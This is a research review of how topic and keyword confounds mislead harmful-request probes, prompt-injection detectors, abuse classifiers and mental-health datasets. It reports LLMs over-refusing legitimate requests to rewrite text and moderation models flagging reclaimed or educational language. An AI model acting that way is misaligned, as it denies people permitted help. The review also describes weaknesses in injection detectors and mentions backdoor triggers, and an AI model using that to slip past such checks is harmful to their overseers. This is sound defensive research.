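Schwarz (2026) built such a test for *The Entanglement Wall*. It consists of 450 pairs of requests, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic. For example, an analyst investigating an attack and a criminal planning one may both ask about the same piece of malware. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed every pair by hand. He then trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca, using a method adapted from Llorente-Saguer's, and tested them on his main set of 70 pairs without further training.

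Across five models, the probes' AUROC was 0.996–0.999 on AdvBench and the safe XSTest prompts, and fell to 0.701–0.860 on the matched pairs. At the thresholds Schwarz had set on the original data, the probes still caught 94–100% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69–99% of the legitimate ones.

The same probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with the 40–80% in *False Sense of Security*. The threshold probably accounts for some of this difference. A support vector machine puts its boundary midway between the classes, whereas Schwarz set his threshold just low enough to catch about 95% of the harmful prompts. When the classes are far apart, a prompt needs a much higher score to be flagged under Schwarz's threshold. A low false positive rate on XSTest is not enough to show that a probe has learned more than topic, since these probes still flagged most of the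 legitimate requests about dangerous topics.

The probes had still learned something beyond individual words. Schwarz trained a word-count classifier on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, and its AUROC fell from 0.976 to 0.535 on the matched pairs, barely above chance. The closest comparison, a logistic regression on activations, scored 0.799–0.893. Within a pair, the original probes scored the harmful request higher 83–93% of the time. They failed as filters mainly because a legitimate request on one topic often scored higher than a harmful request on another, so no single threshold could separate the two groups.

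### Training on matched prompts

If the training data are the problem, a probe trained on safe and unsafe prompts that share vocabulary should do better. Tsatsos tried this with XSTest itself. He divided its 450 prompts into eight groups, each containing safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts. He then trained the probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, a kind of prompt it had not seen in training.

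When both harmful and harmless prompts contained alarming words, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.878–0.931 across four models. The best text-only classifier, which counts short sequences of characters, reached 0.728, so the activations clearly helped.

The advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, another collection of prompts for testing excessive refusal. The same probes scored 0.669–0.840 at separating 655 toxic prompts from 1,319 benign ones that sound harmful, against 0.640 for the text-only classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of those benign prompts but no more than 3% of ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

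Schwarz also trained probes directly on the matched pairs for three of his five models. He kept both members of each pair together, in either the training data or the test data. The table compares the results with those of the word-count classifier.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC, activations | AUROC, word counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench and Alpaca | AdvBench and safe XSTest prompts | 0.996–0.999 | 0.976 |
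| AdvBench and Alpaca | 70 matched pairs | 0.701–0.860 | 0.535 |
| Matched pairs | Held-out matched pairs | 0.980–0.995 | 0.955 |

In the last row, the word counts scored almost as well as the activations, so the activation scores are not strong evidence that the model represents harm. Matching the topic removed one confound, but the harmful and legitimate requests in a pair still ask for different actions. The verbs and stated purposes that express those actions evidently recur from pair to pair, so both kinds of classifier can learn them. An automated judge agreed that the two requests shared a topic in 93% of pairs but found a similar form in only 72%. Schwarz found that activations gave no measurable improvement over the text features on these pairs.

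Schwarz obtained more convincing evidence by training probes on a separate collection of 4,082 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, which included neither the matched pairs nor AdvBench. He fitted a direction to the requests' activations after rescaling to allow for how much activations normally vary. On the 70 matched pairs, this method had an AUROC of 0.945–0.974 and scored the harmful request higher in every pair. A probe can therefore find information in the activations that distinguishes harmful from legitimate requests without training on the pairs. Schwarz also changed the rescaling, the prompt format and the way of combining tokens, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the broader training set alone.

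The best evidence from a test that changes only the data comes from a related problem. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained probes to detect prompt injections in the emails and files that an AI agent reads. In the usual training data, injections tend to appear at a predictable point in the conversation and to make the text longer. A classifier given only positions and lengths reached an AUROC of 0.91–0.98.

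They added two kinds of harmless example to the training data. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" has the injection's formatting but a harmless message. They also added attacks without the usual formatting, so that formatting alone would not predict the label. The table gives the share of harmless cases that the probes flagged, as a median across six models.

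| Probe | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard probe and data | 80% | 98% |
| New classifier, standard data | 59% | 95% |
| New classifier, matched data | 17% | 11% |

The second and third rows use the same classifier, so the large improvement between them comes from the data. The improvement only partly carried over to new applications, where false alarms stayed low but, at the default threshold, the probes caught only 58% of attacks without special formatting, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

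Adding harmless examples also helps less when they are too similar to one another. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) describes retraining two injection detectors with 419 extra benign prompts that use security-related language. False alarms nearly disappeared on curated test prompts but largely remained on 872 benign prompts from outside sources. The detectors may have learned what the curated prompts look like, and so still be relying on surface features.

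Another way to get matched data is to select it from a large collection. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) starts with 161,430 harmful prompts and repeatedly keeps the half that a word-count classifier finds hardest to distinguish from benign ones. After further checks, 13,527 prompts remain. This removes the vocabulary cue without anyone having to write pairs, but it may concentrate labelling errors, because a harmless prompt mislabelled as harmful is also hard to distinguish from benign ones. The harmful labels came from the original dataset, and nobody checked them prompt by prompt.

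Training data may not be the only cause of false alarms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes for chemical and biological weapons react to technical terms even when the training data include plenty of benign science. The paper attributes this to how the probes combine token scores. Most give the highest scores the most weight, so a single alarming term can decide the outcome. The proposed alternative averages the scores of the eight most suspicious stretches of text and penalises isolated spikes in benign conversations. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than a strong existing probe. It still struggled with long professional conversations full of technical terms, where suspicious stretches are easy to find.

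Results also depend on where a probe reads the activations. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended an instruction to classify the message and read the activations at the end of that instruction. They trained probes on several collections and tested them on a held-out one, repeating this across 13 benchmarks. The instruction raised the average AUROC by up to about four points, and for Llama on HarmBench the AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.91. This may explain part of the gap that Wang and colleagues found between asking a model about harm and probing it, since their probes read the activations before anyone had asked the model to judge the prompt. But an instruction to sort messages into classes called "A" and "B", with no mention of malice, worked about as well, so David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

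## Abusive-language datasets collected by keyword

Datasets of online abuse had vocabulary confounds long before anyone trained probes on harmful prompts. In most of these datasets, a word list determines which posts annotators read, and the annotators then decide whether each post is abusive.

Collectors search by keyword because abuse is rare. The team that built the Founta dataset, a large collection of tweets from 2018, estimated that only 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive. To find 1,000 abusive tweets in a random sample, annotators would have to read between about 33,000 and a million. According to *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021), most hate speech datasets come from searches for suspicious keywords or hashtags. Hand-picked keyword lists are hard to replace. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to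 take keywords automatically from controversial Reddit posts, but the tweets it found were only slightly more toxic than unfiltered ones.

### Topic searches and boosted random samples

*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) compares two ways of collecting posts. Biased sampling starts with a search for topics or words that tend to accompany abuse, as in Waseem and Hovy's much-used 2016 dataset, which was built from tweets that contained any of 17 terms. Boosted random sampling starts with a random sample and then adds posts that are more likely to be abusive. The Founta dataset adds tweets that have negative sentiment and contain a term from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of slurs. The Kaggle dataset of Wikipedia comments adds comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks.

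Wiegand and colleagues also separated explicit abuse, which contains an abusive word such as "dumbass", from implicit abuse, which relies on sarcasm, jokes or stereotypes. One of their implicit examples is "i havent had an intelligent conversation with a woman". They used a lexicon of abusive words to estimate how much of the abuse in six datasets was explicit, and trained the same text classifier on each.

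The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the abusive and harmless classes. For the abusive class, F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are abusive, with recall, the share of abusive posts that the classifier flags.

| Training dataset | Sampling | Explicit share of abuse | F1, same dataset | F1, other five datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaggle | Boosted random | 76.9% | 88.2 | 60.3–85.8 |
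| Founta | Boosted random | 75.9% | 87.3 | 61.3–84.7 |
| Razavi | Boosted random | 64.7% | 83.3 | 60.2–73.3 |
| Warner | Biased | 51.3% | 71.8 | 49.3–61.8 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Biased | 44.4% | 80.5 | 53.0–61.7 |
| Kumar | Biased | 32.7% | 70.4 | 55.7–69.3 |

Implicit abuse should be harder to detect because no single word marks it as abusive, and classifiers trained and tested on the same dataset mostly score lower when less of the abuse is explicit. The exception is the Waseem and Hovy dataset, where less than half of the abuse is explicit but the classifier scored nearly nine points higher than on the Warner dataset.

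### Football as a sign of abuse

To explain this, Wiegand and colleagues looked for the words most strongly associated with abuse. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often posts containing a word w are abusive with how often posts are abusive overall:

PMI(w, abuse) = log [P(abuse | w) / P(abuse)].

A PMI of 0 means the word gives no information about abuse, and the highest possible value means it appears only in abusive posts. In the Founta dataset, the ten words with the highest PMI were all insults, slurs or swear words. In the Waseem and Hovy dataset, they were "commentator", "comedian", "football", "announcer", "pedophile", "mankind", "sexist", "sport", "outlaw" and "driver". Many of its tweets discuss whether women should be football commentators, and these discussions often include sexist remarks.

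PMI can exaggerate the importance of rare words, since a word that occurs only once gets the maximum score if the post containing it is abusive. But the association between innocent words and abusive labels does not depend on PMI. *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020) used a measure that gives frequent words more weight and also found "women" and "feminism" closely tied to the sexism label.

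Wiegand and colleagues then tested the classifier on 500 new random tweets that mentioned "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive, so at least 325 of the 350 flagged tweets were false positives. This is a clear case of topic leakage, because neither word was among the 17 search terms.

Removing 25 non-abusive topic words from the dataset lowered the F1 score from 80.5 to 74.7, and removing the search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. The search terms helped the classifier because some, such as "WomenAgainstFeminism", were associated with abusive tweets and others, such as "gamergate", with harmless ones.

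Much of the high score remained after both removals. Wiegand and colleagues point out that the dataset contains other biased words besides the 25 they removed. The classifier may also have recognised individual authors. Two accounts wrote over 70% of the sexist tweets and one wrote 99% of the racist tweets, so the same people's writing almost certainly appeared in both training and test data.

The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy averaged only 58.4 on the other five datasets. It scored 61.2 on Kaggle, where labeling every comment harmless would score about 47. By contrast, the classifiers trained on Kaggle and on Founta did almost as well on each other's data as on their own.

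These comparisons also mix different websites and definitions of abuse. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, therefore applied both sampling methods to the same source. On Wikipedia comments, F1 for the abusive class was 65.6 with boosted random sampling and 52.0 with topic sampling. On a second source, news-site comments, the scores were 33.7 and 28.9. Changing the source made a much larger difference than changing the sampling method, so the table probably overstates the effect of sampling. But a change of source does not explain the football result, because the classifier failed on tweets, the same kind of text as its training data.

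Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding randomly chosen tweets that contain the suspect words, since few of these will be abusive. Limiting the number of posts per author would reduce the other confound.

### How closely the labels follow the keywords

Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, examined three datasets that distinguish abuse from language that is merely offensive. They searched each one for 1,532 slurs and 298 other swear words. The Davidson dataset comes from a search for Hatebase terms and also draws on other tweets by the users that search found. AbuseEval relabels posts from OLID, an earlier dataset collected with milder search phrases such as "you are" and "gun control".

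The first three rows of the table come from Yin and Zubiaga's counts. The last row, calculated from the same counts, is the AUROC for separating abusive and offensive posts from normal ones using only a keyword check.

| | Davidson | Founta | AbuseEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posts with a keyword | 99% | 32% | 15% |
| Abusive posts without a keyword | 2% | 46% | 74% |
| Normal posts with a keyword | 96% | 8% | 6% |
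| AUROC of a keyword check | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.63 |

Checking whether a post contains a keyword is nearly useless for identifying abusive posts in the Davidson dataset, because almost every post contains one, including the normal posts. A classifier can still learn which keywords go with which label. On the Founta dataset, the same check works well even though it ignores context.

Yin and Zubiaga conclude from a chi-squared test that labels depend on keywords most in Founta and least in Davidson. They attribute Davidson's result partly to its instructions to annotators not to judge words in isolation. This ranking is doubtful, because the chi-squared statistic can't get very large when only 220 of Davidson's 24,783 posts lack a keyword. Davidson's annotators labelled 84% of posts containing a keyword abusive or offensive, compared with 22% of those without one. The gap is wider than in AbuseEval,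 where the figures are 72% and 26%.

Yin and Zubiaga also trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on each dataset. All three versions tended to misclassify abuse without keywords as harmless. They also flagged some normal posts because of their keywords, most often on Founta and least often on Davidson. Davidson's nearly 4,000 normal posts with keywords probably helped, since they gave the model examples of harmless uses of such words.

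### B1 and B2

Collectors can look for sampling bias before anyone labels the posts. *Comparative Evaluation of Label-Agnostic Selection Bias in Multilingual Hate Speech Datasets* (Ousidhoum, Song and Yeung, 2020) proposed two measures that compare a dataset's topics with a list of search words. The topics come from latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together.

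Let T be the set of topics, each represented by n words w₁, …, wₙ, and let the list contain m keywords v₁, …, vₘ. Sim(w, v) is the cosine similarity between the vectors that represent two words in a language model's vocabulary. It is 1 for identical words and lower for words with less in common. Then

B1 = average over topics in T of [(1/nm) Σⱼ Σₖ Sim(wⱼ, vₖ)]

B2 = average over topics in T of [maxⱼ,ₖ Sim(wⱼ, vₖ)].

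B1 measures how similar the topics are to the whole list. B2 uses only the closest match in each topic, so it reaches 1 if every topic contains a listed word. Ousidhoum and colleagues describe B2 as a measure of how regularly keywords appear in topics, but a close synonym can also give a high score.

Suppose a topic contains the words "football" and "sexist", and the keyword list contains "sexist" and "feminism". If "football" has a similarity of 0.1 to both keywords, and "sexist" has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.6 to "feminism", the topic contributes (0.1 + 0.1 + 1 + 0.6)/4 = 0.45 to B1 and 1 to B2.

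Both measures depend on the topic model's settings. For a French dataset, B1 was 0.34 with two topics, 0.21 with seven and 0.37 with a hundred. B2 tends to rise as topics include more words, because each topic eventually contains a keyword.

Ousidhoum and colleagues also replaced their general word lists with the terms that the creators of two datasets had used, and the scores changed by at most 0.03. They take this as a sign that hate speech datasets are very similar, but the measures may be insensitive to the choice of list.

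A low score does not rule out the kind of confound Wiegand and colleagues found, because a word like "football" can be a strong sign of abuse in a dataset without resembling any search term. The Founta dataset and the Waseem and Hovy dataset both scored 0.26–0.27 on a version of B1 calculated only on toxic tweets, although classifiers trained on them performed very differently on other data.

### Dialect

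Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a word-count classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They applied the classifiers to tweets by users whose language had been associated with either Black or white Americans by a statistical model that used census data for the places where people tweeted. The tweets in the Black-associated group contain many features of African-American English.

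The classifiers flagged this group more often in nearly every comparison:

| Training dataset | Label | African-American English | White-aligned English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Founta | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

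Part of the gap could come from individual words. A form of the n-word ending in "-a", which African Americans typically use innocuously, was 15 times as common in the first group. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained this word, and then only tweets that contained "bitch".

Most gaps shrank and some reversed, but others remained. Among tweets containing "bitch", the Founta classifier labelled 7.4% of the first group and 2.7% of the second as hate speech. A classifier trained on a partly relabelled version of the Waseem and Hovy data labelled 34.9% and 29.0% as sexist, respectively.

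Every tweet in these comparisons contains the same keyword, so its presence cannot explain the remaining gap. The classifiers must be responding to some other difference between the groups, such as other vocabulary or spelling, and removing the keyword would not remove the bias. However, the experiment did not control for other offensive words, so it does not show that the classifiers penalise innocent features of the dialect.

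The remaining gap can also be in how severe the label is, rather than in how many tweets are flagged. The Founta classifier labelled over 99% of the tweets containing "bitch" as either hateful or abusive in both groups, but the severity of the label differed by dialect.

Keyword searches can introduce this bias by retrieving a lot of harmless text in one dialect. Davidson and colleagues note that African-American English is overrepresented in the Davidson dataset because some Hatebase terms are common in that dialect. Annotators can add to the problem. Garg and colleagues cite an experiment by Sap and others in which annotators were more likely to call a tweet non-toxic after learning its author's dialect or race.

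Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, found a similar pattern in Founta's labels. Of 30 topics, two were especially common in tweets labeled abusive. One of these was strongly associated with African-American English and consisted largely of swearing, often with no clear sign of abusive intent.

All these dialect results depend on the model that assigned tweets to groups, and that model may rely on offensive words. Garg and colleagues describe a dataset whose creators instead labelled authors' race from their Twitter profiles. In that dataset, both keywords from the 2019 experiment were more closely associated with white authors. The creators suggest that those authors used the words in a derogatory way.

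### Newer classifiers

Recent audits still find that moderation systems rely heavily on keywords. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, the machine-learning system that filters chat on the streaming site Twitch. It caught 22% of hateful messages, and about 90% of those it missed contained no profanity. When the researchers replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had missed, it caught all of them.

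A slur makes a message more hateful, so this result alone does not show a mistake. AutoMod's blocking of harmless messages is better evidence. It blocked 89.5% of a set that used sensitive words in educational or empowering ways, even though Twitch's rules allow some such uses. Language models given Twitch's guidelines in a prompt detected hate considerably better than AutoMod did.

Group names can also act as keywords. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) found that five commercial moderation services often relied on terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports the same sensitivity to group names in a classifier built on a large language model. The classifier gave "White people are stupid" a hate probability of 0.53 and "Jews are stupid" 0.69.

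In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested systems on 300 posts that all contained one of three slurs, so detecting a slur gave them no advantage. The systems had to tell reclaimed uses, such as expressions of pride, from derogatory ones. Their agreement with annotators from the affected communities, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 and was worst for the n-word. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, but its developers designed it for chatbot requests, not social media posts.

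The task was partly unfair to the systems because the annotators judged each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group. Some of the systems were older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so current ones may do better. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt helped some models and made others worse. Google's ShieldGemma improved from an F1 of 0.45 to 0.64 after Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is allowed, but it became more lenient towards both reclaimed and derogatory posts and no better at telling them apart.

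*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which models wrongly refused to rewrite hateful text in a harmless form. Swear words appeared in only about half of the refused posts from the Davidson dataset and about 20% of those from the HateXplain dataset. The paper concludes that swear words matter less than the text's overall toxicity. These shares are weak evidence without the corresponding figures for posts that the models agreed to rewrite. If swear words were much rarer in those posts, they could still be an important trigger of refusals.

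Topic leakage may also persist in language models. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) prompted models to invent scenarios and measured which topics they associated with toxicity. Political themes were most strongly associated with false alarms, and more advanced models, such as GPT-4 Turbo, showed sharper stereotypes.

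## Labels assigned by seed words, and the effect of deleting those words

Seed matching labels documents by keyword alone, without the human annotators that most abuse datasets combine with a keyword search. A researcher lists a few seed words for each category, and a program gives each document the label of the category whose seed words appear in it most often. For example, a review whose only seed word is "happy" is labeled positive. The researcher then trains a classifier on these labels.

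A seed list is a keyword filter that assigns text to one of several categories. A classifier can reproduce the filter by learning the listed words, so the obvious precaution is to delete those words from the training text. In *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, Dong, Wang and Shang (2023) tested this precaution on six classification tasks.

### Random errors and errors tied to a word

Seed matching can only label documents that contain a seed word. On AG News, a collection of short news articles in four categories, it labelled 32,359 of 120,000 documents and got about 16% of those wrong.

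| Task | Documents | Share labelled | Wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News | 120,000 | 27% | 16.3% |
| 20 Newsgroups, 5 topics | 17,871 | 43% | 12.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups, 17 topics | 17,871 | 59% | 25.7% |
| New York Times, 5 topics | 13,081 | 72% | 11.5% |
| New York Times, 26 topics | 13,081 | 63% | 31.8% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 10,662 | 9% | 28.4% |

Many of the errors come from words with two meanings. One newsgroup post praised a car's power windows and got the label "computer" because of the seed word "windows". Another reported a circuit judge's order about an abortion protest and got the label "science" because of "circuit".

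These errors lower a classifier's accuracy. On the five-topic version of 20 Newsgroups, a classifier trained on all the seed-matched labels was 80.1% accurate, compared with 90.6% for one trained only on the correct ones. A common remedy is to train a first classifier on everything, keep the labels it is most confident about and discard the rest. This works poorly with seed-matched labels because many of the labels the classifier is confident about are wrong.

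Dong and colleagues ran a control to find out why. They took the same documents with their true labels and randomly changed some labels to wrong ones. The resulting labels had the same overall error rate as seed matching, the same error rate in each category and the same rate at which each category was mislabeled as each other category. A classifier trained on these labels gave reliable confidence scores, so the number of errors was not the problem.

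Suppose 100 out of 1,000 posts about cars are wrongly labelled "computers". If the errors are random, the 100 posts look just like the other 900, so the classifier learns that a post about cars has roughly a 10% chance of being labelled "computers" and has low confidence in the wrong labels. If seed matching caused the errors, all 100 posts contain the seed word "windows", as do many correctly labelled computer posts. The classifier can learn that "windows" means "computers", and will then be as confident about these car posts as about the real computer posts.

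However, the control doesn't prove that the seed word itself is the cause. Documents that seed matching mislabels may also resemble the wrong category in other ways, and making the errors random would remove that resemblance as well. Deleting the seed words is a more direct test.

### Seed deletion and random deletion

In seed deletion, a program removes from each document the seed words for its assigned label. A classifier trains on the shortened documents, and the program uses its confidence scores to choose which half of the labels to keep. A final classifier trains on that half and, over five rounds, adds its most confident predictions on the other documents to its training data. The deletion helps to choose good labels for this final classifier, which is still meant to work on ordinary text.

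Researchers can use random deletion when the seed list is private or lost. They delete most of the words in each document at random, aiming to remove the seed words and keep some useful ones.

To see how likely this is, suppose a document has n_s seed words and n_c other words that indicate its true category. A program deletes each word independently with probability p. All the seed words disappear with probability p^(n_s). All the other indicative words disappear with probability p^(n_c), so at least one survives with probability 1 − p^(n_c). The probability of losing every seed word and keeping at least one other indicative word is therefore

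r = p^(n_s) × (1 − p^(n_c)).

A higher p makes the first factor larger and the second smaller. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p^(n_c) = n_s / (n_s + n_c), so the best deletion ratio is

p* = (n_s / (n_s + n_c))^(1/n_c).

Dong and colleagues assume one seed word per document and count every other word as indicative unless it is a stop word, such as "the". The median for labelled AG News documents is 27 indicative words, which gives

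p* = (1/28)^(1/27) ≈ 0.88 and r ≈ 0.884 × 27/28 ≈ 0.85.

This deletion leaves only about four of the 39 words in a typical labelled AG News document, and gives an r of 0.85. Deleting half the words would give an r of only 0.50, because the seed word would survive half the time. Deleting 99% would give 0.24, because usually nothing useful would be left. At the original ratio, a second seed word in the document would lower r from 0.85 to 0.75. Longer documents allow a higher r. For the New York Times articles with five topics, where n_c is 462, the best deletion ratio is about 0.987 and r is about 0.98.

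In the experiments, accuracy rose and then fell as the deletion ratio increased, peaking at high ratios, as the formula predicts. The table shows micro-F1 out of 100, which for these tasks equals the percentage of documents classified correctly. The last column shows roughly what perfect selection would achieve, using a classifier that starts from only the correct seed-matched labels.

| Task | Seed deletion | Random deletion | Correct labels only |
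| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News | 84.3 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 5 topics | 86.4 | 84.4 | 90.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 17 topics | 73.7 | 76.3 | 81.1 |
| New York Times, 5 topics | 92.4 | 91.7 | 97.0 |
| New York Times, 26 topics | 81.7 | 84.6 | 96.5 |

Deleting the seed words gave the largest improvement over ordinary confidence scores, about 40 points, on the New York Times articles with 26 topics. That task also has the largest remaining gap to perfect selection, so deletion still misses many errors there.

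Random deletion could help regardless of seed words, because a classifier trained on a few random words from each document can't memorise the documents as easily, and this often improves accuracy. Dong and colleagues tested this on both versions of 20 Newsgroups by repeating random deletion while always keeping the seed words. This kept only one or two extra words per document, but the classifier did significantly worse. When they removed all the seed words first and then deleted other words at random, it did only slightly better than with ordinary random deletion. These results are strong evidence that seed words cause much of the harm.

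Random deletion did not significantly improve X-Class, a method that labels documents by how closely their overall meaning matches each category. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because X-Class doesn't rely on seed words. If so, deletion does little unless a document's label depends on only one or two of its words.

### When the remaining words are the confound

In topic classification, the researcher wants the classifier to learn the words left after deletion. One newsgroup post was labeled "computer" because it contained "mac". Without that word, the post still mentions serial ports and devices, which are good evidence that the label is right.

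When seed words split a dataset into trusted and untrusted parts, those words are a confound, because a detector can use them to recover the split. Deleting them removes that clue, but the detector can still use differences in topic between the two parts.

In the formula for r, the factor 1 − p^(n_c) is the probability that at least one indicative word survives deletion. In a trusted/untrusted split, the indicative words are the vocabulary that surrounds the filter's terms, so this factor is the probability that some topic leakage remains. At the best deletion ratio for AG News, it is 27/28, or about 96%. At a ratio of 99%, it is still 24% and the average document has less than one word left, so no deletion ratio removes the topic and keeps the text usable.

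Dong and colleagues had true labels for testing, so they could also check whether deletion had helped. A researcher who scores a detector against the filter's labels can't check this.

Deleting seed words can also change the target property when that property depends on how a model behaves. If the filter's list includes a backdoor trigger, deleting the trigger from a prompt will usually make the backdoored model behave normally. The prompt is then no longer anomalous, so a detector should not flag it. Dong and colleagues suggest using this effect as a defence, because random deletion during training could weaken the link between a trigger and the attacker's chosen label, even if nobody knows the trigger. They leave this for future work.

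### Reddit users who report a diagnosis

Some mental-health datasets remove whole posts. *SMHD* (Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues, 2018) looked for Reddit users who had written phrases such as "diagnosed with" close to the name of one of nine conditions. It removed every post that appeared in a mental-health forum or contained a mental-health term, so a classifier has to identify the diagnosed users from their other posts. Removing a whole post also removes the words around the listed term, which should reduce topic leakage more than deleting single words does.

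In a check of 900 posts that matched the phrases, an average of 95.8% did report the diagnosis. This precision depends on the matching rule, which requires the condition's name to appear within 40 characters of the diagnosis phrase. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) began with a looser rule that accepted the phrase and the condition anywhere in the same post. Only 4,679 of the 12,724 matching posts met the paper's stricter criteria for a first-person disclosure.

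Reported diagnoses are also unverified. Ma and colleagues cite a study by Ernala and others in which models trained on common social-media substitutes for a diagnosis performed poorly on clinically diagnosed patients. Removing posts cannot fix this, because the problem is in the labels.

Cohan and colleagues do not report how well their classifiers work with the removed posts left in, so their results can't show how removing them affected accuracy. Wolohan, Hiraga and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Linguistic Traces of Depression in Topic-Restricted Text*, made this comparison on a different Reddit dataset. They labelled users who had started a thread in Reddit's main depression forum as depressed, and took control users from a general question-and-answer forum. They then removed all posts from 17 forums related to depression and dropped any user left with too little text.

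| | All posts | Depression forums removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depressed users | 4,947 | 4,324 |
| Control users | 7,159 | 7,153 |
| Accuracy | 81.8% | 78.7% |
| AUROC | 0.786 | 0.752 |
| F1, depressed users | 0.729 | 0.681 |

The drop in accuracy understates how much worse the classifier became, because the share of control users rose. Labelling everyone a control user would have been right 59.1% of the time before the removal and 62.3% afterwards, so the classifier's advantage over this rule fell from 22.7 points to 16.4. The AUROC does not depend on the balance between the groups, and its margin over chance fell by about an eighth.

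The classifier kept most of its ability after the removal, possibly because depressed people write differently whatever the subject. Wolohan and colleagues found some support for this in the use of "I", which made up roughly 6.3–6.8% of depressed users' words before the removal and 5.8–6.3% afterwards, compared with 4.7–5.0% for control users. Words expressing sadness also remained more common among depressed users, although the gap roughly halved.

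Topic leakage could explain the same results. Wolohan and colleagues removed posts by forum, so a user's comments about depression in any other forum stayed in the data. Someone who posts in a depression forum may also write more about loneliness or a break-up, and such posts tend to contain "I" and sad words. The comparison shows that the classifier works without posts from the depression forums, but not whether it detects a general writing style or a preference for personal subjects.

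SMHD also filtered its control users differently from its diagnosed users. Cohan and colleagues excluded any control user who had used a listed term in any post, but removed only the posts containing those terms from diagnosed users. The list included ordinary expressions such as "suffering from", so the control group consists of people who had never used any of these expressions in their available posts. Cohan and colleagues had a good reason for the rule, because diagnosed users were more likely to use such terms almost everywhere on Reddit, even in a politics forum. But the rule filters people by keyword, and removing posts from diagnosed users doesn't undo its effect on who is in the control group.

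Control users also write shorter posts, averaging 26 tokens, while the averages for the nine diagnosed groups are between 45 and 53. The filter may have contributed to this difference, since people who write long posts have more chances to use a listed term. Cohan and colleagues suggest cutting posts to a fixed length for classification, but note that length could be a real sign of some conditions.

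*MindSET* (Mankarious, Zirikly and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to newer Reddit posts about seven conditions and removed a longer list of forums. Classifiers that used only word counts reached F1 scores of 85–89. On SMHD, the best scores for the same conditions were 45–58 in the original tests by Cohan and colleagues and 70–76 in later work by Dinu and Moldovan.

Much of the gap between the MindSET and original SMHD results comes from the ratio of control users to diagnosed users, which strongly affects F1. MindSET's tests used equal numbers of each, while SMHD has at least nine control users for each diagnosed user. For depression, the MindSET classifier found 83% of diagnosed users with a precision of 88%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 11% of control users. With nine control users for each diagnosed user, the same error rates would give a precision of about 45%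 and an F1 of about 58, close to the 54 in the original SMHD tests.

Mankarious and colleagues highlight an 18-point improvement for autism over Dinu and Moldovan's result, but they compare a word-count classifier given all of a user's posts with a language model given single posts from SMHD. With the same kind of model and the same number of posts, the improvement was six or seven points. They report no test with the mental-health posts left in, so MindSET doesn't show how much the removal matters either. The high word-count scores do show that plenty of vocabulary still separates the two groups after the removal.

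Other datasets remove much less. The eRisk 2017 dataset contains 137 Reddit users who reported a depression diagnosis and 755 control users. It omits only the post that identified each diagnosed user. Many of the control users were active in the depression forum, so the topic is a weaker clue than in SMHD. But a diagnosed user may have mentioned the diagnosis in other posts, which remain in the dataset.

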